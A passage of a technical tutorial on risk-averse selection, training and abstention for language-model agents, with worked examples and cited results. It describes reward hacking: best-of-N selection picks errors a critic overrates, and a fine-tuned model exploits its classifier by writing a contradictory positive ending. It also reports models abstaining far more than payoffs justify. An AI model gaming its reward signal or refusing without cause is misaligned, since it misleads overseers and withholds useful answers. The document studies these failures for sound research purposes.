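An agent can also combine the mean and CVaR. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) does this for models that generate data by removing noise step by step, weighting the mean by 1 − λ and CVaR by λ. With the worst tenth of outcomes as the tail, action 1 scores 4 − 54λ, so a 2% weight on CVaR is enough to make action 2 score higher.

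The entropic value is −(1/β) log E[exp(−βZ)]. The exponential makes large losses count far more than large gains, and β sets how much more. For small β, the value is close to the mean of Z minus β/2 times its variance. Here the preferred candidate changes at a β of about 0.0056.

These rules are unnecessary if the payoffs already express how bad each outcome is. Action 1 has the higher mean only while its possible loss is below 60, so a developer who considers the loss worse than that can record it as, say, −70 and use the mean. Risk rules are more useful when the payoffs are in money or points and the developer wants to set a general level of caution. The entropic rule is equivalent to adjusting the payoffs and using the mean, because it chooses the same action as maximising the mean of the utility −exp(−βZ) (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *DARC*).

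Unlike CVaR, the mean-deviation rule penalises unusually good outcomes as well as bad ones, because both increase the standard deviation. Suppose action 3 yields 3 with probability 0.9 and 103 with probability 0.1. It never yields less than action 2, but its mean is 13 and its standard deviation is 30, so the rule ranks it below action 2 whenever k exceeds 1/3. CVaR over the worst tenth of outcomes is 3 for both actions.

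However, CVaR is harder to estimate. If an agent simulates action 1 ten times, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that the loss never occurs, and the estimated CVaR is then 10 instead of −50. With 50 simulations that chance falls to 0.5%, but a loss with a probability of 1% would still be missing from 100 simulations more than a third of the time.

### Outcome risk, uncertain scores and disagreement

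The spread of outcomes, uncertainty about a critic's score and disagreement among samples can all be expressed as a standard deviation, so it is easy to put the wrong one into a risk rule. Suppose the two actions come up in separate decisions, and the agent draws ten new samples for each. In the first decision, the developers have a million past results for action 1, and all ten samples recommend it. In the second, the agent has no record of action 2. Its critic scores the action three times, giving 1, 3 and 8, and only five of the ten samples recommend it.

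| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of outcomes | 18 | 0 |
| Uncertainty about the score | Almost none | Large |
| Disagreement among samples | None | Large |

Only the spread of outcomes describes what can happen after the agent acts. An agent that penalised disagreement or uncertain scores would treat action 1 as safe, although it loses 50 one time in ten. Uncertainty about the score is still a reason for caution in a single decision, because the true payoff might be low. More evidence reduces that uncertainty, but it doesn't change the odds of a loss from action 1.

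A lower confidence bound accounts for uncertainty about the mean by subtracting a margin that shrinks as results accumulate. The table of rules used a 95% bound for a normal distribution, 4 − 1.645 × 18/√n, assuming the past results had the same mean and standard deviation as the true distribution. The bound rises above 3 after about 880 results. From then on the agent chooses action 1, because this rule only guards against overestimating the mean.

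Zou and colleagues derive a similar bound for choosing among K candidate answers, each with n ratings. The main part of the margin is proportional to σ√(log(K/δ)/n), where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails for at least one candidate. They distinguish this estimation error from disagreement between people, which would remain even if every user gave a rating. When an agent serves many users, this disagreement means that the same answer can have good outcomes for some and bad outcomes for others. Half of them may hate an answer even if the developer knows its average rating precisely.

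An agent can get some idea of how uncertain a score is by comparing scores from several critics. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine the scores of reward models, which are critics trained to give a text a single score: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for variance between the models. Suppose three critics give one answer 8, 8 and 2 and another answer 6, 6 and 5. The first answer has the higher mean, 6.0 against 5.7, but an agent using the lowest score would choose the second, because its lowest score is 5 rather than 2.

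Using the lowest score instead of the mean protects against a critic that greatly overrates an answer, as long as at least one critic does not overrate it. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the same minimum while training a model on people's preferences. Zou and colleagues offer a softer version, the entropic formula applied to the critics' scores, which moves from the mean towards the minimum as its parameter grows. With the parameter at 1, the two answers score 3.1 and 5.5. If all the critics make the same mistake, as models from different companies often do, none of these methods will reveal it.

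### Why the highest score is too high

Best-of-N selection draws N candidates and returns the one with the highest critic score. If all the candidates are equally good and the critic's scores contain independent, normally distributed noise, it returns the one whose score has the largest upward error. The highest of N noise values is below x only if all of them are, so its distribution is Φ(x)^N, where Φ is the normal distribution function. This maximum averages 1.54 standard deviations for 10 candidates and 2.51 for 100. If ten answers all deserve a 6 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score will average about 7.5.

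When candidates differ in quality, part of the winner's lead in score reflects higher quality and the rest is noise. If quality and noise are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, each accounts for half of the lead on average. The score then overstates the winner's quality, but the winner still gets better as N grows.

Accuracy falls with more samples only if the critic is least reliable on the candidates it scores highest. Suppose 50% of samples are right, 49% are wrong and score below the right ones, and 1% are wrong but score above everything else. Best-of-N then returns a right answer if at least one sample is right and none comes from that 1%, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.49^N.

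| Candidates | 1 | 6 | 10 | 100 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 93% | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |

Generating a few candidates helps because the critic can usually tell correct ones from incorrect ones. With hundreds of candidates, there is almost always an incorrect one that the critic scores highly. Selecting such candidates is called reward hacking or over-optimisation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which this must eventually happen, and proposes HedgeTune, which tunes the strength of selection to stop near the point where actual quality peaks.

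### Experiments with cautious selection

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty from the critic's score when a candidate looks unusual. They first train a small network on ordinary answers to predict the critic's internal representation of each one. The network predicts badly on answers unlike those it has seen, so its error serves as the penalty. The agent returns the candidate with the highest value of

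critic's score − λ × prediction error

Yu and colleagues tested this with up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B. They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, but also used it on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell in the table gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Questions | Critic's score alone | Penalty alone | Score minus penalty |
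|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K with 512 candidates, combining the critic with the penalty was 9.6 points more accurate than using the critic alone. The 15.5% gain that Yu and colleagues report is relative, and appears to compare the best accuracy of one method with the final accuracy of the other. Giving the penalty 60% to 80% of the weight worked best. A network trained to predict random features instead of the critic's features was much less useful, reaching at most 74.9% accuracy with 512 candidates.

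On the two harder sets, ignoring the critic worked best. With 512 candidates, the critic's top-scoring answer to BigBench-Hard questions was right only 1.7% of the time, so selecting by its score favoured wrong answers. A penalty can't correct for a critic this bad unless it completely outweighs the critic's score.

Some of the gain may come from avoiding badly formatted answers. In Yu and colleagues' example, the answer the critic ranked first among 1,000 was long and wrong, and ignored the required format for the final number. The accuracies on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard are low enough to suggest that format was a frequent problem. The main comparison also leaves out a plain vote, an obvious alternative for questions with short answers.

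Another approach limits how far the selected answers may depart from the model's usual output. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) tests such a method, InferenceTimePessimism, with a budget of 8,192 candidates. In four comparisons on MATH, its improvements were 3.4, 18.4, 41.5 and 26.7, compared with 3.3, 15.4, 41.7 and 21.7 for ordinary best-of-N. The margins of error were about 4 each, and the comparison used the best setting of the method's caution parameter, so this is weak evidence of an advantage. Yu and colleagues consider the method too conservative because it also penalizes good answers that are unusual.

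*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) combines best-of-N with minimum Bayes risk. A candidate scores higher if it resembles the other samples, so an unusual one needs a higher critic score to be chosen. Comparing every pair of candidates takes a lot of compute when there are many.

Zou and colleagues compared several of these methods on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests, and had several people rate each answer. Their own method, DARC, selects the candidate with the best entropic value. A variant first keeps the candidates whose entropic value is close to the best, then returns the one whose ratings or scores vary least. The last column shows the CVaR over requests, which is the average for the tenth of requests with the lowest results.

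| Selection method | Average human rating | Average for the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7.56 | 6.73 |
| HedgeTune | 7.79 | 7.12 |
| Penalty for unusual answers (Yu and colleagues) | 7.82 | 7.15 |
| Regularised best-of-N | 7.71 | 7.26 |
| DARC | 7.84 | 7.36 |
| DARC, least variable of the best | 8.08 | 7.62 |

All the cautious methods raised both figures. In a separate test with an automatic critic and answers from Llama-3.1-8B, they lowered the average critic score from 4.53 to 4.46 for the DARC variant and to 4.09 for Yu and colleagues' penalty. A small loss in the critic's score is therefore compatible with a gain in people's ratings, as expected if ordinary best-of-N was partly selecting errors.

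DARC made the most difference where people disagreed. On the 20% of requests with the least disagreement, its variant tied with best-of-N 80 times out of 100, won 11 times and lost 9. On the 20% with the most disagreement, it won 51 times and lost 4.

An agent seldom has several human ratings for each candidate, so Zou and colleagues also tried a substitute, the standard deviation of a critic's scores when they reworded the answer without changing its style. This measures the critic's sensitivity to wording, a kind of uncertainty about the score. Its rank correlation with human disagreement was 0.65, or 0.41 after controlling for average score and length. The 20% of requests with the highest values included 64% of the requests that people disagreed on most. The substitute can help decide which requests a person should check, but it is only a rough guide to how widely opinions of a particular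 answer vary.

### Training a model on its worst outputs

Selection can only choose from the candidates a model produces, but developers can also use CVaR during training to make bad candidates rarer. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, a program samples outputs, scores them with a reward model and adjusts the language model to raise the average score, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Very good outputs can offset very bad ones in that average.

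*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) changes which outputs the model learns from. Training begins with every output in each batch, so that the model sees enough good examples. It then gradually drops the highest-scoring outputs until only the worst 40% remain in one task and the worst 20% in another.

The tasks were to continue film reviews in a positive tone and web comments without toxic language. The table shows the two experiments with complete results. "Worst prompts" are those with the most negative or toxic openings. Perplexity measures how improbable a fixed set of ordinary texts is under the trained model, so lower is better.

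| Model and task | Training | Worst prompts | All prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, film reviews | Ordinary | −1.51 | 1.01 | 22.1 |
| GPT-J, film reviews | Risk-averse | −1.11 | 1.24 | 23.0 |
| GPT-2, toxic web text | Ordinary | 2.44 | 4.29 | 147.3 |
| GPT-2, toxic web text | Risk-averse | 2.83 | 4.58 | 155.2 |

Risk-averse training raised the average reward as well as the reward on the worst prompts. This is surprising, because a model trained fully to maximise the average should not have a lower average than one trained for something else. The result may be partly because training was short and low-scoring outputs had the most room for improvement. The training objective also included the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The higher perplexity suggests that the risk-averse models moved further, so their higher reward may have come with a larger penalty.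 Each result in the table comes from a single training run.

The same classifiers supplied the training reward and the test scores, so these models could also have learned to exploit errors in the scoring. One review opening called a film awful and its plot stupid, then began a sentence about the acting. The risk-averse model continued the sentence with "was fantastic". The classifier rewarded the positive tone even though the review now contradicted itself.

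Liu and colleagues trained a model with an adjustable level of caution. The developer sets this level by supplying α with the prompt, and a small added network uses α to alter some of the model's parameters. Liu and colleagues applied CVaR to the outputs for each prompt separately. Chaudhary and colleagues instead picked the worst outputs from a batch with many prompts, which puts more emphasis on difficult prompts.

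The table shows results for Pythia-70M, a very small model, on film reviews, a test of harmful responses, and toxic web text. Each cell gives the average score for the worst 20% of outputs, then for the worst 80%. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Training | Film reviews | Harmful responses | Toxic web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% of outputs | 0.66, 0.79 | 8.48, 9.14 | −0.105, −0.086 |
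| Worst 90% of outputs | 0.29, 0.89 | 5.57, 8.74 | −0.292, −0.094 |
| Adjustable | 0.67, 0.90 | 8.54, 9.19 | −0.105, −0.083 |

Training on the worst 10% greatly improved the worst outputs in all three tasks. It reduced the broader average only for film reviews, from 0.89 to 0.79, where the standard deviation between runs was about 0.25. Two of the film-review figures also can't describe the same set of outputs. If the worst 20% of outputs averaged 0.29 and the worst 80% averaged 0.89, the outputs between them would have to average 1.09, but the score is a probability and can't exceed 1. These figures are therefore poor evidence for the size of any trade-off.

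The adjustable model did about as well as separate models trained for each level of caution. An independent judge, Gemma 4 31B, chose the separate models' outputs in 49% to 56% of comparisons. The added parameters increased the model's size by about 1%.

Liu and colleagues also tried stating the desired level of caution in the prompt, without further training the model. On the test of harmful responses, this raised the average for the worst 20% of outputs from −2.83 to 0.98, still far below the adjustable model's 8.54. The prompted model, Pythia-70M, had not been trained to follow instructions, so a more capable model might respond better.

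## Deciding whether to answer, ask or abstain

An agent that has picked its best candidate can still decline to return it. The decision should depend on how likely the candidate is to be right and how serious a mistake would be.

### The threshold for answering

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs λ and abstaining earns 0. If the candidate is right with probability p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is positive when p(1 + λ) exceeds λ, so the agent should answer only if

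p > λ/(1 + λ)

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits this kind of rule to Chow (1970). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) starts from the threshold instead. An evaluator who wants answers only above a confidence of t sets the penalty at t/(1 − t), which is 1 for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 for 0.9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

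In the ten-sample example, answer A has a vote share of 0.6. We assume this share is calibrated, meaning that 60% of answers with this share are right. At λ = 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the agent should answer because it gains 0.2 on average. At λ = 3, the penalty in the earlier examples, the threshold is 0.75, and the agent should abstain because answering would lose 0.6 on average.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that a wrong decision loses, on average, (1 + λ) times the distance between p and the threshold. Small errors in confidence therefore matter more when the penalty is high. At λ = 9, an agent that mistakes a 0.8 chance of being right for a 0.9 chance loses an average of one point per answer, as much as a right answer earns.

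Abstaining may also carry a penalty. If the payoff for abstaining is *a* instead of 0, the threshold becomes (*a* + λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 3, a loss of 0.5 for each unanswered question (*a* = −0.5) lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.625. All these thresholds maximise the average payoff. A developer who wants more caution can apply a risk measure such as CVaR to the outcomes.

### Asking a person or a stronger model

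Suppose the agent can also ask a person, who is right with probability q, and each question lowers the agent's score by c. Asking has an expected score of q − λ(1 − q) − c, which is higher than that of answering when p is below q − c/(1 + λ). With q = 0.95 and c = 0.3, the three options compare as follows for an answer with p = 0.6.

| λ | Answer | Ask | Abstain | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
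| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | Ask |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | Ask |
| 15 | −5.4 | −0.1 | 0 | Abstain |

At λ = 1, an agent without this option would have answered. At λ = 15, even the person's 5% error rate is too high to justify the fee.

A person or a stronger model is usually less accurate on hard questions, so the best option can also vary by question. The next table uses λ = 3 and a stronger model that costs 0.3 per call.

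| Question | Agent right | Stronger model right | Answer | Call | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 0.6 | 0.5 | Answer |
| Medium | 60% | 90% | −0.6 | 0.3 | Call |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | −2.2 | −1.7 | Abstain |

Developers call a series of increasingly capable models a cascade. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) gives each model except the last two thresholds. The cascade returns the model's answer if its confidence is above the upper threshold, abstains at once if it is below the lower one, and otherwise calls the next model. Abstaining early saves the cost of calling a model that would probably also abstain. The developer picks the thresholds that minimise

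P(the cascade answers and is wrong) + u × average computing cost + v × P(the cascade abstains)

where u and v are weights. Under the payoffs used here, an abstention earns 1 less than a right answer and a wrong answer earns 1 + λ less, so v is 1/(1 + λ), or 0.25 at λ = 3.

*Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) uses a similar objective but passes a question to a human expert instead of abstaining. Confidence determines whether the larger model takes over from the smaller one, and a separate measure of uncertainty determines whether the expert does. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), the smaller model can hand over partway through an answer, based on a running estimate of whether it will succeed.

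The developer should measure q on the questions that the agent would pass on, because accuracy on all questions can be much higher. In Ding's simulation, sending low-agreement questions to GPT-4.1 did not help, because GPT-4.1 was no better at them. (An agent may also ask a user what a request means, which is a different decision and arises mostly in longer tasks.)

### What models do when told the payoffs

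Developers could state the payoffs in the prompt and let the model decide. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* with four-option questions from MedQA (medical licensing exams), MMLU (57 school and university subjects) and GPQA. They kept the questions the same and changed only the stated reward for a right answer and penalty for a wrong one. Refusing always earned 0.

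A random guess among four options breaks even when a right answer earns 3 points and a wrong one loses 1. A model should always answer if the terms are better than that, but if they are worse, it should answer only when it is confident enough. The table gives the share of GPQA questions that each of three models refused.

| Right, wrong | Best policy | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
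|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1 | Refuse all | 7% | 42% | 6% |
| 1, −8 | Answer above 89% confidence | 6% | 22% | 5% |
| 1, −4 | Answer above 80% confidence | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| 4, −1 | Answer all | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| 8, −1 | Answer all | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| 1, 0 | Answer all | 1% | 2% | 2% |

All three models answered far too often when the penalty for mistakes was high. GPT-4o's scores imply that it was right on only about 52% of these questions, yet it refused only 6% of them when the penalty for a wrong answer was eight times the reward for a right one. It also refused a few questions when even a guess would have raised its expected score, but this hurt its score much less than answering too often did.

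The models could calculate expected values. Wu and colleagues replaced the exam questions with a gamble on four boxes, one of which held a prize, and the models refused 93% to 100% of the time when the odds were against them. For the later version of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, the researchers read 100 outputs from each experiment and found that the models had calculated an expected value in 95 of the gamble outputs but only 4 of the exam outputs.

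Wu and colleagues therefore split the work into three calls. In the first, the model answers the question. In the second, it states its confidence. In the third, it receives both along with the payoffs and decides whether to answer. They compared this with a single prompt that asks for all three steps. The scores below are averages over six models. A score of 1 means every answer was right, and refusing every question scores 0.

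| Right, wrong | Questions | Payoffs not stated | Payoffs stated | Three steps, one prompt | Three calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −8 | MMLU | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.39 | 0.01 |
| 1, −8 | MedQA | −0.62 | −0.57 | −0.60 | −0.16 |
| 1, −8 | GPQA | −3.66 | −3.47 | −3.43 | −1.31 |
| 1, −4 | MMLU | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 1, −4 | MedQA | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 1, −4 | GPQA | −1.59 | −1.52 | −1.67 | −0.94 |
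| 4, −1 | GPQA | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Using three separate calls gave by far the best results when wrong answers were heavily penalized. It lowered the score when guessing improved the expected score, because the models had more chances to refuse. Even with three calls, the models would have scored higher on GPQA by refusing every question at either of the high penalties. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also scored higher on GPQA with separate calls, but still below zero.

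GPT-4o's results on GPQA suggest that poor confidence estimates were part of the problem. With three calls, it scored −0.05 when the penalty for a mistake was 8 but −1.12 when the penalty was only 4. It probably often stated a confidence between the two thresholds, 80% and 89%, so it refused most questions at the higher penalty and answered many at the lower one. In a separate comparison on MMLU, hiding the model's reasoning from the second call improved calibration, and the final score rose in 10 of 12 cases.

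### Applying the threshold outside the model

A program can also decide whether to answer or abstain by comparing the model's stated confidence with λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues tested this on ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with penalties from 0 to 100. When the models made the decision themselves, they hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty rose, even when the prompt told them to base the decision on their confidence. On HLE's expert-level questions, letting the program decide raised every model's score at penalties of 10 or more, but all still scored below zero, which is the score for abstaining on every question. The models' stated confidence was too high, so the program still let through too many wrong answers.

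A model can abstain often without following a confidence threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions, scoring an abstention as t, a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Under this rule, the best policy is to answer only when confidence is above t. At t = 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 points, so the models were responding to being offered "I abstain" as a reply and hardly at all to the value of t.

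Moon also gave the models the probability that a candidate answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold t. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones seem to do somewhat better. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B responded to a stated threshold, but a one-point rise in its confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. Moon also cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a stated threshold of only 10%.

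Training may change this. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that models trained with rewards of 1, 0 and −λ learn to abstain at a rate that suits the λ used in training. Training a separate model for each penalty worked better than giving one model the penalty in its prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) claims that its model is the first single model to follow different stated thresholds.

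The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and train a separate selector to decide which answers to release. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), such a selector released answers to more TriviaQA questions than a calibrated confidence filter did, with a lower error rate. However, the study did not establish that the selector abstains reliably across datasets.

Training can lower a model's error rate by making it abstain well or answer better. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) separates the two effects. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it fixes five of these errors, spoils two right answers and abstains on 20 questions, 12 of which it had answered wrongly. Changed answers remove a net three errors and abstaining removes 12, which leaves 15 errors among 80 answers, or about 19%.

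### Setting a threshold from labelled questions

The threshold λ/(1 + λ) applies only to a calibrated probability. Conformal methods can work with an uncalibrated score because they set the cut-off using questions with known answers. Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) do this for sampled reasoning in *Pause and Reflect*.

1. Sample 16 chains of reasoning for a question and extract the final answers.
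2. Score each chain, for example with a reward model, and give it a weight of e to the power of its score.
3. Take a weighted vote, and compute the winning answer's share of the total weight.
4. Do this for n labelled questions. For each possible cut-off, count the questions that the agent would answer wrongly because the share of a wrong answer exceeds the cut-off.
5. Choose the lowest cut-off at which (count + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α, the permitted rate of confident errors.
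6. On new questions, return the leading answer if its share exceeds this cut-off, and abstain otherwise.

With 200 labelled questions and α = 0.1, the cut-off may let through at most 19 wrong answers, because 20/201 is just below 0.1.

The method guarantees that the probability of the agent answering a new question and being wrong is at most α. This probability is an average over possible sets of labelled questions and over new questions. The guarantee assumes that the labelled questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition. The guarantee also requires that the sampling and scoring of chains not use the right answers.

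The guarantee would hold if the developer also knew the right answer to the new question and chose the lowest cut-off that allowed at most α(n + 1) confident errors among all n + 1 questions. The new question is equally likely to be any of them, so its chance of being a confident error would be at most α. The developer doesn't know the answer, so step 5 adds 1 to the count as if the new question were an error. The resulting cut-off is at least as strict as the one the developer would choose knowing the answer. The guarantee therefore still holds, because a stricter cut-off can turn confident errors into abstentions but can't create new ones.

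The table shows averages over 20 random splits of the data, each with 200 labelled questions for setting the cut-off. MATH-Hard contains the hardest problems from the MATH competition set. The last column is calculated from the others using the payoffs for λ = 3.

| Questions and model | α | Answered | Accuracy of answers | Answered and wrong | Payoff per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
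| MATH-Hard, Qwen3-8B | No abstention | 100% | 53.4% | 46.6% | −86 |
| | 0.10 | 55% | 83.2% | 9.4% | 17 |
| | 0.05 | 45% | 90.2% | 4.6% | 27 |
| | 0.02 | 4% | 91.4% | 0.3% | 3 |
| GSM8K, R1-Qwen-1.5B | No abstention | 100% | 87.4% | 12.6% | 50 |
| | 0.10 | 95% | 90.1% | 9.4% | 57 |
| | 0.05 | 80% | 94.9% | 4.2% | 63 |
| | 0.02 | 59% | 97.0% | 1.9% | 51 |

The guarantee covers the share of all questions that the agent answers wrongly, not the error rate among its answers. On MATH-Hard with α = 0.10, about 17% of the answers it gave were wrong. A smaller α isn't always better, because the agent also abstains on some questions it would have answered correctly. With these payoffs, α = 0.05 was the best of the three targets in both cases.

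Most of the gain in accuracy came from abstaining. Gu and colleagues applied the same procedure to a plain vote, and at α = 0.05 the accuracy of the answers was nearly the same (90.1% and 94.2%). With the weighted vote, the agent answered more questions, 80% instead of 65% on GSM8K. A plain vote among 16 chains has few possible vote shares, so the cut-off often has to be stricter than necessary.

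### When the average guarantee fails

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate on one type of question. Suppose 80% of an agent's questions are routine and 20% involve an unusual kind of contract. If the agent answers 2% of the routine questions and 42% of the contract questions wrongly, its overall error rate is still the promised 10%. A developer can set a separate cut-off for each type, but each type then needs its own labelled questions. With α set at 0.05, each type needs at least 19, because with fewer the method abstains on everything.

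A developer also has only one set of labelled questions, which may be unrepresentative. For Qwen3-14B on MATH with α = 0.05, the rate of confident errors averaged 5.0% but exceeded 5% in 45% of the random splits. More labels reduce this variation. For Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K with α = 0.10, the standard deviation of the rate fell from 4.0 percentage points with 50 labelled questions to 1.1 with 500.

The guarantee no longer applies when new questions come from a different source. Gu and colleagues set the cut-off on GSM8K with α = 0.10 and applied it to the harder MATH problems, then reset it using only 25 labelled MATH problems.

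| Model | Confident errors, cut-off from GSM8K | Confident errors, cut-off from 25 MATH problems | Answered with the new cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 40.9% | 6.1% | 19% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 26.1% | 8.4% | 41% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.3% | 5.4% | 62% |

Going from the harder set to the easier one made Gemma far too cautious, and it answered only 9% of the GSM8K questions. Qwen3-1.7B had similar measured accuracy on both sets, so its error rate changed less. An agent's developers can't count on accuracy staying similar when the questions change, so they should keep labelling a sample of recent ones. Moon saw a similar problem with P(True). A threshold calibrated on TriviaQA did worse on PopQA, another set of factual questions, than the models' own decisions with the "I abstain" line at t = 0.75.

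Some conformal methods do not guarantee correctness. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025) set the basic filter in *Unsupervised Conformal Inference* without labels. The filter guarantees that a new response will usually fall within the range of typical responses, but a wrong answer that the model keeps repeating also counts as typical.

*TECP* (Xu and Lu, 2025) builds sets of answers that should contain a correct one with a chosen probability. It keeps only questions for which at least one sampled answer was correct, so the guarantee does not cover the rest. With a permitted error of 10%, the sets contained nearly nine of the ten sampled answers on average, which gives an agent little help in choosing one.

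### Confident errors on a risk-coverage curve

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 20 wrong. For each model, the sampled answers agree completely on 40 questions, mostly agree on 30 and are divided on the other 30. The first model makes 0, 5 and 15 errors in these groups, and the second makes 6, 5 and 9. If an agent answers the questions with the highest agreement first, the risk-coverage curve for the first model shows error rates of 0%, 7% and 20% at 40%, 70% and 100% coverage. The second model's error rates at the same coverage levels are 15%, 16% and 20%.

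| Share answered | Error rate, first model | Error rate, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | 7% | 16% |
| 40% | 0% | 15% |
| 10% | 0% | 15% on average |

The second model's curve is flat below 40% coverage. The remaining questions all have the same agreement, so the agent can only choose among them at random, and about 15% of its answers will be wrong however few it gives. At λ = 9 it may answer only when the chance of error is below 10%, so it should abstain on every question. A conformal method with α = 0.05 would also abstain on every question, because no agreement cut-off below 1 removes the six unanimous errors.

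Qwen3-14B's average error rate on MATH was 13.2% when it answered every question and 6.5% when it answered 77% of them. With α = 0.02, the method abstained on every question in 90% of the random divisions. In the other 10%, it answered about 56% of the questions, and 5.3% of those answers counted as wrong. On 35 of the 1,300 questions, all 16 chains gave the same answer and the grader rejected it.

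At least 24 of those 35 answers were right, but the grader compared text exactly and rejected forms such as −1/4 where it expected −0.25. Correcting these grades would lower the error rate at 56% coverage to about 2%, so grading faults caused most of this error floor. They also make the agent abstain too often, because the method needs accurate labels to choose its cut-off. Grading faults are unlikely to explain more than a small part of the errors for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, where Ding found that 48% of high-agreement answers were wrong.

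The weights in Gu and colleagues' method can't lower the floor either. When all the chains give the same answer, that answer gets all the weight, even if the reward model gives every chain a low score. A rule that also used the scores themselves could still withhold some of these answers.

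## Combining the signals in one decision

Agreement, stated confidence and a critic's score can each miss errors that another catches, so an agent may do better with several of them. It then has to combine them into one probability to compare with the threshold λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer.

### More samples or a second signal

With a fixed budget, a developer can draw more samples for one signal or add a different signal. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared these options on gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. Their 17 tasks covered mathematics, other technical subjects, and a group labelled humanities that also includes law, business and psychology. For each question they drew ten samples, each with a stated confidence, then repeatedly picked one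 to eight of them at random to simulate smaller budgets.

They averaged the stated confidence over the samples that gave the majority answer. Their combined signal is the unweighted average of this mean confidence and the agreement. The table shows AUROC, averaged over models and tasks.

| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Other technical subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
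| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence | 5 | 0.797 | 0.779 | 0.723 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 5 | 0.868 | 0.815 | 0.764 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

With two samples, adding agreement to stated confidence raised AUROC by 10.8 points in mathematics, 4.4 in other technical subjects and 4.5 in the humanities, without further model calls. Drawing six more samples but still using only stated confidence raised it by 8.0, 2.5 and 2.2 points. Combining both signals with two samples beat using either signal alone with eight samples on 14 of the 17 tasks. The exceptions were GPQA Diamond, law and AIME.

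Del and colleagues conclude that the signals complement each other most in mathematics, and suggest that training focused on mathematics may be the reason. Much of the difference comes from AIME, which has only 60 problems but makes up a third of the mathematics average. Adding agreement raised AUROC on AIME by 22.3 points, with standard deviations of 5 to 8 points. On the two larger mathematics sets, the average gain was 5.1 points, about the same as in other domains. However, six extra samples raised the AUROC of stated confidence on those two sets by 4.7 points, roughly twice as much as in other domains.

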